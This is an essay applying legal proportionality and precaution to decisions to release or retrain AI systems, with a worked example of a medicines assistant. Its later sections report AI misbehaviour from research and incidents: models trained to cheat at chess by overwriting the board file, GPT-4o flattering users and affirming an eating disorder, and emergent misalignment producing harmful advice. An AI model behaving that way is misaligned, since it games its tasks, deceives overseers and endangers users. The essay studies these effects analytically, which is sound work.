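# Proportionality tests for irreversible changes from deploying or retraining AI systems

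## The decision and the two principles applied to it

A proportionality test for an AI system is a way of deciding whether the expected benefit of releasing or changing the system justifies effects that nobody can undo. The decision is usually an ordinary one. Suppose a company runs an assistant that several million people use. Its engineers have prepared an update that answers questions about medicines more fully and scores higher than the current version on their tests. The company has to decide whether to release it.

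The assistant's behaviour comes from training on data, not from rules its makers wrote. In training, a program runs the model on many examples and repeatedly adjusts a very large set of numbers inside it, called weights, so that its outputs move closer to the ones its makers want. The weights determine how the model behaves. Retraining is any further training that changes the weights of an existing model. It includes fine-tuning (more training on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose) and reinforcement learning (the model produces answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely). The engineers retrained the assistant to change its answers about medicines, but the same weights also produce its answers on every other subject.

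Deployment means making a model available to real users. If the company keeps the weights on its own computers and lets people send in questions, it can fairly easily perform a rollback, which replaces the released model with an earlier version. The company could also publish the weights so that anyone can copy, run and modify them, which is called an open-weight release, but then it has no way to reach the copies. Even a rollback restores only the model, so it does not help someone who has already changed a dose because of a wrong answer. Here, an irreversible change is an effect that nobody can undo, or that people can undo only with a burden or delay out of proportion to the benefit that justified it.

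Two existing principles bear on such a decision, though neither was developed with software updates in mind. Judges use proportionality to decide whether a government's action is excessive, and regulators use precaution to decide whether they may act on incomplete knowledge.

### The legal test

German administrative judges developed the proportionality test in the late nineteenth century to restrain the police. Grimm (2007), in *Proportionality in Canadian and German Constitutional Jurisprudence*, traces it to Prussian cases in which a vague statute left officers wide discretion over people's liberty and property. The police needed a lawful purpose and a means that could serve it, and they had to use a less intrusive means if one was available. Some judges also asked whether the intrusion was in balance with the goal. Germany's Constitutional Court, founded in 1951, applied the same requirements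 to legislation. It first explained them in detail in the Pharmacy Case of 1958, on the freedom to practise a profession, and in 1963 extended them to every infringement of a fundamental freedom. Stone Sweet and Mathews (2008), in *Proportionality Balancing and Global Constitutionalism*, write that by the end of the 1990s virtually every effective system of constitutional justice had adopted the main parts of the test, with the partial exception of the United States.

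The test begins once a claimant has made a plausible case that a government measure infringes a right. The judge first identifies the measure's aim and decides whether it is legitimate, then takes three further steps. In Germany any aim that the constitution does not forbid is legitimate, so hardly any law fails because of its aim.

A measure is suitable if it can help achieve its aim at all. A slight contribution is enough, and the test mostly rules out absurd measures. Grimm's example is a German hunting law that required falconers to pass a shooting test, although they hunt with birds, not guns.

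A measure is necessary if no milder one would have achieved the aim as effectively. Grimm observes that it is usually easy to think of a milder measure but much harder to find out whether it would have the same effect.

The judge considers balance last, weighing what the measure achieves against the burden it places on the people whose right it limits. A measure that has already failed on suitability or necessity is disproportionate whatever its benefits, so the judge does not reach this step.

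Courts that share this outline emphasize different steps. Most Canadian laws that fail the test fail on necessity, while the great majority of German laws that fail do so on balance. This matters because necessity is largely a factual question that can be tested by trying the alternative, while balance requires someone to say how much one good is worth in terms of another.

The European Court of Justice applies a test similar to the German one. In *The Queen/Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food, ex parte FEDESA and Others* (1990), a case about an EU ban on giving hormones to farm animals, the Court held that a ban on an economic activity must be appropriate and necessary for a legitimate objective. Where several appropriate measures exist, the authority must choose the least onerous, and the disadvantages must not be out of proportion to the aim. Quimbee's *R v. Minister of Agriculture,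 Fisheries and Food ex parte Fedesa* summarises the challengers' three objections: the ban was unsuitable, because nobody could enforce it and it created a dangerous black market; it was unnecessary, because educating customers would address their worries better; and its disadvantages outweighed its benefits. The Court upheld the ban.

### Three versions of precaution

A judge who weighs a measure needs some idea of what it does. The precautionary principle is for cases where that knowledge is missing, and it holds that serious or irreversible threats can justify protective action before the science is certain. Three well-known texts start from this idea but set out quite different commitments.

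The mildest version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). When there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment, states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. They can still argue that the damage would be minor or that the measure costs too much. Principle 15 contains no rule about who has to prove what.

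Six years later, 32 scientists, activists, scholars and treaty negotiators met at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation in the United States, and agreed on a much stronger principle. Their statement appears in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), from the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), which convened the meeting. It drops the conditions that the harm be serious or irreversible and that measures be cost-effective, and it puts the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity rather than on the public. The participants wanted these changes because they thought risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis gave new products the benefit of the doubt and then left the victims to prove what had harmed them. They also wanted potentially affected people to take part in the decision, and every alternative to be examined, including doing nothing.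 Critics of this "strong" form of precaution think it would block nearly everything.

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) is a guide for officials who have to use the principle, and it is correspondingly hedged. Officials must first have identified a potentially dangerous effect, and scientific evaluation must have left the risk too uncertain to determine. Any measure they then take has to meet six conditions:

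- It is proportional to the level of protection that the authorities have chosen.
- It does not discriminate between comparable situations.
- It is consistent with similar measures already in force.
- It rests on an examination of the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting.
- It remains open to review as new scientific data arrive.
- It can assign responsibility for producing the missing evidence.

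Proportionality here means that a total ban is sometimes the only possible response to a risk and sometimes an excessive one. Review means that a measure stays in force while the science is incomplete and the risk still seems too high, so its end depends on new knowledge rather than a fixed date. Because the European Commission in effect made proportionality a requirement of precaution, its version is the easiest of the three to combine with the legal test.

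A dispute over virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed, shows how little proof a precautionary measure can need. The World Health Organization and other bodies had recommended ending the practice, immediately or gradually, for fear that it would make human medicines useless. Times Higher Education reported that nobody had proved a link to resistance in humans when the EU's Council of ministers banned the drug from feed. Pfizer, the world's only producer, sued. It argued among other things that the Council had misapplied the precautionary principle, but the EU's Court of First Instance rejected all its claims in 2002, according to a case summary from UNEP, the United Nations environment agency.

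The precautionary principle has no single agreed definition. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2015), found that most experts do not think it calls for bans or for a reversed burden of proof, so the Wingspread statement's position on the burden of proof is a minority one.

### From judging a ban to judging a release

In all of these cases somebody wanted to stop or limit an activity, and the question was whether they had justified the restriction. The company with the medicines update is not restricting anybody, so applying the test to its decision requires reassigning the roles. The deployment takes the place of the government measure, and the people who live with its effects take the place of the citizen whose right is at stake. As the developer, the company takes the place of the government and must justify the deployment.

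| | Asked about the hormone ban | Asked about the medicines update |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate aim | Is the purpose of the ban lawful? | What is the update for, and who gains from it? |
| Suitability | Can a ban protect consumers at all? | Do people get better answers, or did only the test score rise? |
| Necessity | Would educating customers work as well? | Would a link to the official leaflet, or a trial with a few users, work as well? |
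| Balance | Does the protection outweigh the loss to producers? | Does the gain to users outweigh what nobody can undo? |

The reversal makes a large difference in the necessity row. In the hormone case, the milder alternative was an argument for the companies, but here it counts against the company, which has to explain why it did not choose that alternative.

The test's history offers a decent argument that the reversal is legitimate. Prussian judges stepped in because officers had power over people, wide discretion in using it, and nobody they had to persuade first. A developer that replaces the model behind a popular assistant overnight is in a somewhat similar position, although its users, unlike bystanders, can leave.

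The analogy is loose in places, though. A court's test starts from an infringed right, but an altered assistant often infringes none, so this test needs a different trigger. The natural candidate is an irreversible change that falls on people who did not choose it. German judges' leniency about aims doesn't carry over either. Grimm infers that they accept almost any purpose because a democratic legislature is entitled to choose its own, and no electorate gave the company such a mandate. The most awkward difference is that the company has no judge. Stone Sweet and Mathews stress that proportionality is a procedure and does not produce answers by itself. A company that applies it to its own product can reach whatever answer it likes, unless it records its reasons where others can check them.

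If a government forbids the update, the ban still has to pass the original test, and if the company ships it, the release has to pass the reversed one. A total ban and an overnight release to everybody may both be disproportionate when a limited trial would have been enough. Legal scholars writing about AI have mostly looked at the government's side. For instance, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue from the precautionary principle in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states have an international obligation to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction, even though scientists do not agree on the probability. It is a separate question what developers owe in the meantime, beyond the duties that EU law already places on providers of AI models.

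### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. If objectors carry it and cannot show that the medicines update is harmful, the company releases the update. If the company carries it and cannot show that the update is safe enough, the old version stays in use. Who carries the burden usually makes no difference when there is plenty of evidence, but it largely settles the decision when there is little.

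When objectors carry the burden of proof, harmful changes get through. The damage may surface late and be spread thinly over millions of users, and the people it hurts may never connect it with an update. When the developer carries the burden, good changes are held back, and a patient who would have received a better answer doesn't find out what she missed. The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* gives a large-scale example of this second kind of loss. Opponents of nuclear power argued on precautionary grounds that no benefit could justify the risk of an accident. The OECD asks whether, given what climate scientists have since established, supporting nuclear power might have been the truly precautionary choice.

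One can put the burden of proof on a developer and ask for good evidence without asking for certainty, because *who* must prove something and *how much* they must prove are separate choices. A common complaint is that no producer could ever meet this burden. Hathcock (2000), in *The Precautionary Principle*, writing as an officer of the Council for Responsible Nutrition, a trade association, called "proof of safety" for new foods an impossible demand. He is right if proof means certainty, and the same would be true for language models. For some products, the EU already puts the burden on producers without requiring certainty. As EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle* explains, consumers normally have to show that a product is dangerous, but not for medicines, pesticides and food additives. For other products, regulators can shift the burden to the producer case by case, but never as a general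 rule.

Germany's Constitutional Court dealt with limited evidence differently in its 1978 Kalkar decision, on the risks of nuclear plants. The judges had no evidence about a new reactor technology and declined to substitute their own opinion for the legislature's, but they required the legislature to monitor how the technology developed and amend the law if necessary. This approach may suit software, since companies monitor and amend their products all the time. Releasing a product, monitoring it and correcting it is a reasonable plan if the company can undo the product's effects, but otherwise monitoring does little more than record the damage.

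So the burden of proof should probably depend on whether an effect can be reversed. The company can release on ordinary evidence and monitor the results for effects that a rollback would repair. But it should have to justify the release beforehand if the effects on other people are irreversible, with stronger evidence the graver the harm and the more people it could affect. This is closer to the European Commission's position than to the Wingspread Statement, because it shifts the burden only for particular effects, not for the whole activity.

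### The steps of the test

No known law or developer's policy prescribes a complete sequence of steps for such decisions. The sequence below combines steps from several fields, with the main source of each in brackets.

1. State the aim of the change and check that the change serves it (constitutional law: legitimate aim and suitability).
2. List the effects that nobody could undo, and estimate how far they would spread (risk assessment).
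3. Look for a more reversible route to the same benefit (constitutional law: necessity).
4. Score the remaining harms against the benefits (constitutional law for the balance, economics for the methods).
5. Choose the timing: release now, test for longer, or widen access in stages (economics of decisions under uncertainty).
6. Ask whether the threat is grave enough for precaution to override the balance (environmental law and risk ethics).
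7. Check whether any of these answers fails because the system's behaviour is learned (AI safety research).

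## Listing what cannot be undone and how far it will spread

Once the company has stated what its medicines update is for, it has to list the effects that nobody could undo. If it defined "irreversible" loosely, the list would never end. The legal scholar Sunstein points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) that any decision is irreversible if described narrowly enough, because time runs in one direction. A couple who spend July in Greece can never spend that July anywhere else. Likewise, someone who reads a bad answer on Tuesday will always have read it, even if it didn't affect anything she did.

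### Three meanings of "irreversible"

Some effects are physically impossible to undo. Nobody can bring back a patient who died after taking the wrong dose, or make a stranger forget a diagnosis the assistant disclosed.

Undoing other effects is possible but would cost too much. If an AI assistant garbles ten thousand of a clinic's records, the staff could in principle check each one against the paper files. Sunstein doubts that a clear line separates such cases from the impossible ones. People can restore many lost forests, but the price is sometimes prohibitive, so asking what restoration would cost is more useful than asking whether it is possible.

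A loss can also be irreversible because nothing else would replace what is gone. One of Sunstein's examples is a wild river that people value for its origins and history, which an artificial watercourse would not replace. He adds that paying for the river is not the same as restoring it, though its value is still finite, since people trade unique things against money all the time. For AI systems, the nearest equivalent may be the written record of a small language filling up with fluent but faulty machine text faster than its speakers can write.

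In the later paper *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), Sunstein counts a loss as irreparable if nothing can restore the earlier state or if the available remedies are not enough. He notes that outsiders may never know whether a remedy was enough. This matters a good deal for software, because the company can send every user a correction about a dose but can't see who went back to the right one.

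The inventory needs the size of each effect as well as its duration, because a permanent effect can be minor, like the loss of a wisdom tooth. In Sunstein's account, permanence mostly amplifies a harm that is already worth worrying about. He also warns that irreversible losses often follow from every option in a decision. If the company keeps the old version, some patient will miss a warning about two drugs that she should not combine, and a rollback can't help her either. The inventory should include such losses under the option of not releasing.

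Economists use "irreversible" in another sense, for money that an investor can't recover, such as the cost of the training run. Such costs matter for the timing of a release but are little help in judging what happens to users.

### What a rollback restores

With those meanings in hand, the company can go through the effects one at a time, starting with its own computers and moving outward.

If the company kept the old weights file, a rollback can restore the weights exactly within hours. When engineers call a release reversible, they are thinking of the weights, and they are right about that part of the system.

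Copies of a model that other people have downloaded keep working even if the company deletes the file from its own site. Whether publication is worth this loss of control is a separate dispute.

Information the model has disclosed also cannot be taken back, although withdrawal prevents further disclosure. How much this matters depends on what people could have found out anyway. Most of what the assistant explains about medicines is already in the official leaflets, so the lasting effect is small. It would be much larger if the update had also made the assistant better at explaining how to turn a common medicine into a poison, or if the assistant had repeated one user's medical history to another.

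Many assistants can also send messages, place orders, edit files and make payments through outside systems. Rolling back the model changes what the assistant does next, but it doesn't reverse the actions already completed. Whether anyone can reverse them depends on the outside system, not the model. A pharmacy can cancel a repeat prescription until the parcel leaves the building. Nobody can unsend an email that its recipient has read, and a deleted record can be restored only if some other organisation kept a backup. So for every tool the assistant can use, the company should write down who could undo an action and how long they would have.

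Changes in users' habits are harder to see. Suppose some users stop phoning their pharmacist because the updated assistant answers so fully. After a rollback, they get the older, less complete answers but may still not phone. For these people the rollback itself does harm, at least for a while, so that harm also belongs in the inventory.

Institutions change more slowly than individuals, and they also change back more slowly. A clinic that relies on the assistant may give other work to the nurse who used to answer questions about medicines. It could reverse that decision, but becomes less likely to as the months pass. Sunstein discusses a 1989 environmental case in which Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, reasoned that officials are less willing to tear down a nearly finished project than one they have just begun, so a court that wants them to consider the environment has to make them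 do it early. Similarly, the clinic's change would be easy to reverse at the start but can become practically permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

### How an effect spreads through other products

So far the inventory covers only the people and organisations that deal with the assistant directly. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, name four levels at which a failure can become systemic, meaning that it disrupts a whole system and not just one part:

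- A single model that many organisations depend on fails.
- Several models fail in the same way or set one another off.
- A model inside a large online platform creates feedback loops or spreads harmful behaviour.
- A model becomes part of how institutions such as courts, banks or police forces make decisions.

They treat potential irreversibility as one of four criteria of systemic risk, next to the scale of the damage, harm to a group that exceeds the sum of individual harms, and complexity. (The EU's AI Act has its own definition, which they consider too narrow.)

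A change spreads most simply through a shared base model, which other companies build products on. For example, a pharmacy chain, an insurer and a maker of fitness apps could all send their customers' questions to the model behind the assistant. When the company replaces that model, all three products behave differently, although none of the businesses changed anything. Hacker and colleagues describe the same pattern with a biased model whose errors appear in hiring, lending and content moderation at once.

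A rollback takes effect in products of this kind as fast as it does in the assistant, but it doesn't change a product whose makers fine-tuned a published version, because that product has its own weights. The company may not know that such a product exists. The inventory should therefore count the customers of customers, and list the products that a rollback would fix separately from those it wouldn't.

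### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also affect other models without being part of them. Developers often build a smaller or cheaper model by distillation, in which a "student" model trains on the outputs of a "teacher" model. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that the student can pick up more than what the outputs are about, an effect they called subliminal learning.

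Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They instructed a teacher model to love a certain animal, actor or politician, then had it continue lists of random numbers. A filter removed anything that was not a correctly formatted number. They kept 10,000 of the 30,000 continuations and used them to fine-tune a student that started from the same base model as the teacher. A control student was trained on numbers from a teacher with no such instruction. They then asked both students neutral questions about their favourites.

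In one case, with a Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while the student whose teacher favored Trump named him in about 78%. But the effect varied widely. Preferences for politicians transferred more strongly than preferences for animals, a few animals became less popular after training, and Ministral, a French model, showed almost no effect.

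This is hard to inventory because inspecting the data may not reveal the problem. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell number sequences from a panda-loving teacher apart from ordinary ones. Its score means it would pick the teacher's sequence 53% of the time when given one of each, compared with 50% for guessing. Looking only for a suspected trait may not be enough either. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a teacher's output can strengthen related traits in the student, sometimes more than the trait the researchers gave the teacher.

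In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether a teacher model can pass on traits more consequential than a fondness for pandas. In one experiment, the teacher plays chess against a program that it can beat only by cheating, for example by overwriting the file that holds the board. They altered the teacher so that it tried to cheat in every game, then trained students only on number sequences it had generated. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the same model without this training and at most 7.3% for students of an unaltered teacher.

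These chess students trained on the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens in each sequence, which carry more information than plain text. A developer can see these probabilities in its own models, but an outsider who collects published answers usually can't. Plain text was enough to transfer a less worrying skill. A student trained on a teacher's ordinary answers, none of them about counting letters, went from 27.3% to 59.8% accuracy at counting letters in a list of words.

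Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. When they fine-tuned all the weights instead, the effect disappeared. The effect also depended on the standing instructions given to the student model. Wolves appeared in 50.4% of one student's answers when it had the same instructions as in training, and in 12.9% when it had none.

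In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, however, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did get transfer when they trained all the weights of a model, though it had only 160 million, which is tiny by current standards. Transfer therefore doesn't require LoRA, but nobody has yet shown how often it occurs in commercial developers' large training runs.

Researchers agree more that the relationship between the two models matters. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different bases. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports none in either direction between Qwen and OLMo, an open model. Tang and colleagues did detect such transfer in their small models, but it was weak. When teacher and student shared a base model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any control student, typically by 35 percentage points. Across two different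 architectures, this happened in 14% of cases, typically by 2.5 points.

A hidden trait is therefore most likely to spread to the company's own next model, if that model starts from the same base and trains on the assistant's answers. The company can at least reduce this risk by recording which model produced which training data. Without that record, it could roll back the assistant and later reintroduce the trait through the next model.

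### Machine text in later training data

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a similar case. In November 2025, the company noticed that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The increase did not look alarming, and OpenAI traced it only months later, when GPT-5.4 showed a bigger one.

ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins came from an optional "Nerdy" personality. A scoring procedure meant to encourage a playful style had been giving higher marks to answers that mentioned creatures. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of the mentions of goblins. As a side effect of retraining, the habit also appeared in answers without the personality.

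OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4. The retirement did not fix GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Its training examples contained many goblins and gremlins, and it mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 had, although it never offered that personality. OpenAI eventually added an instruction to its programming tool telling the model to stop mentioning them.

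OpenAI describes a loop in which a model picks up a habit, produces text that contains it, and passes it on when that text becomes training data. OpenAI doesn't say how much of GPT-5.5's goblin problem came from reused text and how much came directly from the faulty scoring. Either way, withdrawing the feature did not remove its effect from the next model. Mentioning goblins is also about the easiest trait to detect, because anyone can search for the word. A slight tendency to understate the side effects of medicines would be harder to detect, because there is no comparable word to search for.

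Text that leaves the company is even harder to trace. Users paste the assistant's answers into websites, and other developers collect those websites as training data. Many pages may repeat a particular error after the model that produced it is gone. For the inventory, this concern is more relevant than the popular worry that models will degenerate by training on one another's output, because the experiments behind that worry tend to discard all human writing, and real developers don't do that.

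### The same mistake in many places

If ten clinics use ten assistants that make unrelated mistakes, a patient who gets a bad answer at one clinic will probably get a better one at the next, but if all ten use the same assistant, the patient will get the same bad answer again.

Using different models helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. Among 349 models answering harder questions, the figure was 42%, against about 13% for chance. Models from the same developer agreed more often on wrong answers, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

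To measure the effect on people, the researchers simulated a job market with real résumés. Each firm ranked the applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked at random, an applicant's chance of getting no interviews would be 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If all firms used the same model, the share would be 75%, because every firm would interview the same quarter. Some of the applicants who got no interviews may have been a poor fit.

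Kim and colleagues also found a benefit in a second simulation, where each firm could hire only one person. Applicants who got a job did better on average when all the firms shared a model, because the firms made offers to the same people, who could pick the job they liked best. The company should therefore ask who would be harmed by a shared error and whether those people have alternatives.

More recent measurements support this. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and reports correlations between their errors of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that the errors rise and fall together exactly. Some of the answers may have been in the training data, which would distort the figures. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) raises the more basic objection that how much agreement is "too much" depends on how much one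 would expect from independent models. Two independent models can fail on the same question just because it is hard. This weakens any claim that the developers' methods *caused* the overlap, though the cause makes little difference to someone whom every model misjudges.

Correlated errors also delay detection, which may be their most important effect on the inventory. People often notice a mistake because two sources disagree, but models that share an error agree. Many developers use one language model to grade another's answers, and Kim and colleagues found that such a grader marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake. If the company checks its update mainly with other models, it will probably find the shared errors last.

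### Exposure before withdrawal

How much damage the update can do before anyone stops it depends on three numbers:

*exposure = people reached per day × (days to detect the harm + days to withdraw the update)*

Suppose the update reaches 100 million people a day, the company takes 3 days to notice that it is harmful, and withdrawing it takes 1 more day. The exposure is 100 million × 4, or 400 million person-days. That could be 100 million people who used the assistant on all four days, or up to 400 million who each used it on one day. The calculation assumes that the update reached everyone from the first hour and that nobody got the old version back before the final hour.

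Exposure does not always cause harm, and most of it has no lasting effect. To estimate what will remain after the withdrawal, the company has to track each effect separately. The proportions below are invented, and a real company would have to get them from trials, complaints and samples of conversations.

If one person-day in 10,000 includes a wrong answer about a dose, the update produces 40,000 such answers. If one in ten users who receive a wrong answer acts on it, 4,000 people take the wrong dose. If nine tenths of them see the correction and recover fully, the remaining 400 suffer some lasting harm, so a tenth of this effect outlasts the withdrawal.

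Habits, by contrast, fade instead of ending on a particular day. Suppose that 1 million users stop consulting a pharmacist on the first day of the update, and that after the update is withdrawn, half of those still not consulting one start again every 30 days. Ninety days after the withdrawal, 125,000 people are still going without advice. The habit accounts for 4 million person-days without a pharmacist while the update is live and another 43 million afterwards (1 million × 30 days, divided by the natural logarithm of 2), so more than nine tenths of the effect comes after the withdrawal.

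Slow detection makes all of this worse. If the company takes 30 days to notice the wrong doses instead of 3, exposure rises to 3.1 billion person-days and the number of people with lasting harm rises to 3,100, or probably more, since people would be taking the wrong dose for longer. Withdrawing the update in half a day would reduce exposure by an eighth in the 3-day case, but by less than 2% in the 30-day case. For subtle harms, most of the exposure comes before anyone has a reason to roll back the update. OpenAI took about four months from first clearly seeing the goblins to retire the personality behind them.

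### The inventory for the medicines update

The finished inventory has a row for each effect. In the table below, the figures for weights, doses and habits come from the worked example, and the other entries are rough judgments that a company would have to replace with its own evidence. "Residue" is what remains after the company has withdrawn the update and done what it reasonably can to repair the damage. If the company has no idea what to enter, it should write "unknown" rather than zero, because it has to justify irreversible effects on other people.

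| Effect | Reach | Time to detect | Time to reverse | Residue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed weights on the company's computers | 100 million people a day | 3 days | 1 day | None |
| Downloaded copies, if the company publishes the weights | Anyone with a copy | Unknown, since the company can't observe their use | Never | Every copy that its owner keeps |
| Wrong doses | 4,000 people | 3 days for the pattern, longer for each case | Days for most people, never for some | 400 people with lasting harm |
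| Disclosed knowledge | Whoever asked, and whoever they told | Days to never | Never | Everything that people could not have found elsewhere |
| Actions on outside systems | Every system the assistant can change | Minutes with good logs, months without | Depends on the owner of the system | Messages that people have read, data without a backup |
| Users' habits | 1 million people | Months, through surveys | Half of those affected every 30 days | 43 million person-days without a pharmacist's advice |
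| Reorganised clinics | Their staff and patients | Months | Months to years | Lost skills, and arrangements that nobody reopens |
| Products with their own fine-tuned weights | Their users, whom the company may not know | Unknown | Whenever each maker retrains | Products that nobody maintains |
| Later models that trained on the assistant's answers | All users of those models | Months, or never for a trait nobody tests for | One new training run or more | Traits that filters miss |
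| Errors that many organisations share | The same people, wherever they turn | Longer than for a single organisation's error | 1 day for the model, longer for the decisions | Chances that people lost, such as a job or a treatment |

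## What retraining can change besides its target

Most of the harms in that inventory follow from the update's subject. For example, anyone who changes how an assistant talks about medicines will think of wrong doses. But the update may also change answers that have nothing to do with medicines, and the company won't find those changes unless it checks for them.

The same weights produce every answer, so retraining the assistant on one subject can change its answers on others unless the engineers add examples of those too. The company runs a single version for everybody, so a side effect reaches all users at about the same time. Test results for the old weights are weak evidence about the new ones, so each retraining needs its own assessment, even if the company tested the assistant thoroughly before its first release.

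### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and withdrew it within days. The update was meant to make the default personality of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, feel more intuitive and effective, according to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the first of the company's two accounts.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an April update made ChatGPT more flattering. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI grades answers with several scores, including correctness, safety and whether users like them. The update added a score based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery.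 The thumbs-based score probably contributed, since people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

The update did well on almost every check. Results on OpenAI's fixed sets of test questions generally looked good. People seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. The safety tests mostly covered harm that a malicious user could do with the model. No test tracked flattery, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while.

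The only warning came from the experts who chat with each new OpenAI model before launch. Some of them reported that this one "felt" slightly off. They complained about its tone and style but did not name flattery as the problem. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable numbers and decided to launch, which it later described as the wrong call. The A/B test was a poor way to settle the matter because it measured much the same thing as the new score, namely whether people liked an answer when they saw it.

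OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that the model's flattery was a problem. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the flattery, and on Monday it started a full rollback that took about 24 hours. OpenAI took about three days to recognise the problem and two more to remove it, whereas the goblins lasted four months.

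ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time. OpenAI said the updated model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article about the update, retells an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger pangs and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them. OpenAI did not estimate in either of its accounts how many people acted on such answers. But if a woman broke off contact with her sister that weekend because ChatGPT agreed that she should, rolling back the update would not have repaired their relationship.

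OpenAI's engineers had merged all the changes into one model, so the company couldn't withdraw the thumbs-up score alone. Removing the flattery presumably meant losing the fresher data too. Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Flattery is a plausible by-product of training on users' approval, but retraining can also have much stranger side effects. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported one that appeared after they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole and no warning about it. In conversations unrelated to programming, the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice, although the training data contained none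 of this. They called the effect emergent misalignment, using "misaligned" to describe a model that gives malicious or harmful answers its developers never intended.

The researchers also trained two control models, one of them on secure answers to the same requests. The other learned from the same insecure answers, but the requests asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither model became broadly misaligned in the researchers' tests. They concluded that training on insecure code causes broad misalignment when only bad intentions would explain the code.

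How often the model misbehaved depended heavily on which questions it was asked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) gives the original rates as 20% on eight questions that Betley's team picked because the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions the team had fixed in advance.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports later experiments that are closer to the medicines update. The team generated 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on the wrong answers in any of these fields made it broadly misaligned, while training it on the correct ones did not. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. OpenAI's summary of this work, *Toward understanding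 and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), describes a model trained on bad car maintenance advice that listed robbing a bank first when asked for ten ways to make money quickly.

The company in the example won't deliberately train on bad advice, but some of its examples may be wrong. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and subtly wrong health answers, broad misalignment appeared once a quarter of the answers were wrong. A careful company will probably keep its error rate well below that. But a pattern of activity in the model associated with villainous characters was already stronger when 5% of the answers were wrong, while ordinary tests still detected no misalignment.

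Training on insecure code does not make every model misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models on the insecure code twice each, with different random starting conditions. Only two became misaligned both times, and both have more than 200 billion weights. The researchers also saved copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, an earlier checkpoint had learned at least 90% of the task and showed no significant misalignment. They conclude that the misalignment results mostly from training for too long, and that developers can avoid it by stopping early.

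Stopping early is less reassuring for a medicines update. All 12 models trained on reckless medical advice instead became misaligned, and no checkpoint had learned 90% of the task without becoming misaligned. The comparison is a little unfair because some test questions are about harm and safety, which training on reckless medical advice directly teaches models to get wrong. But the result suggests that stopping early helps least when the training and the side effect concern similar things.

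### Training the behaviour away again

If the company discovers a side effect like this after release, it may want to train the model further to fix the problem while keeping the rest of the update. This works well in simple experiments. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on 120 examples of secure code. The misalignment disappeared from their test, apart from one ambiguous answer. Fine-tuning on a similar amount of correct health advice left 0.5% misalignment. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports low misalignment after most such repairs in three open models, whether or not the corrective examples resembled the original bad ones.

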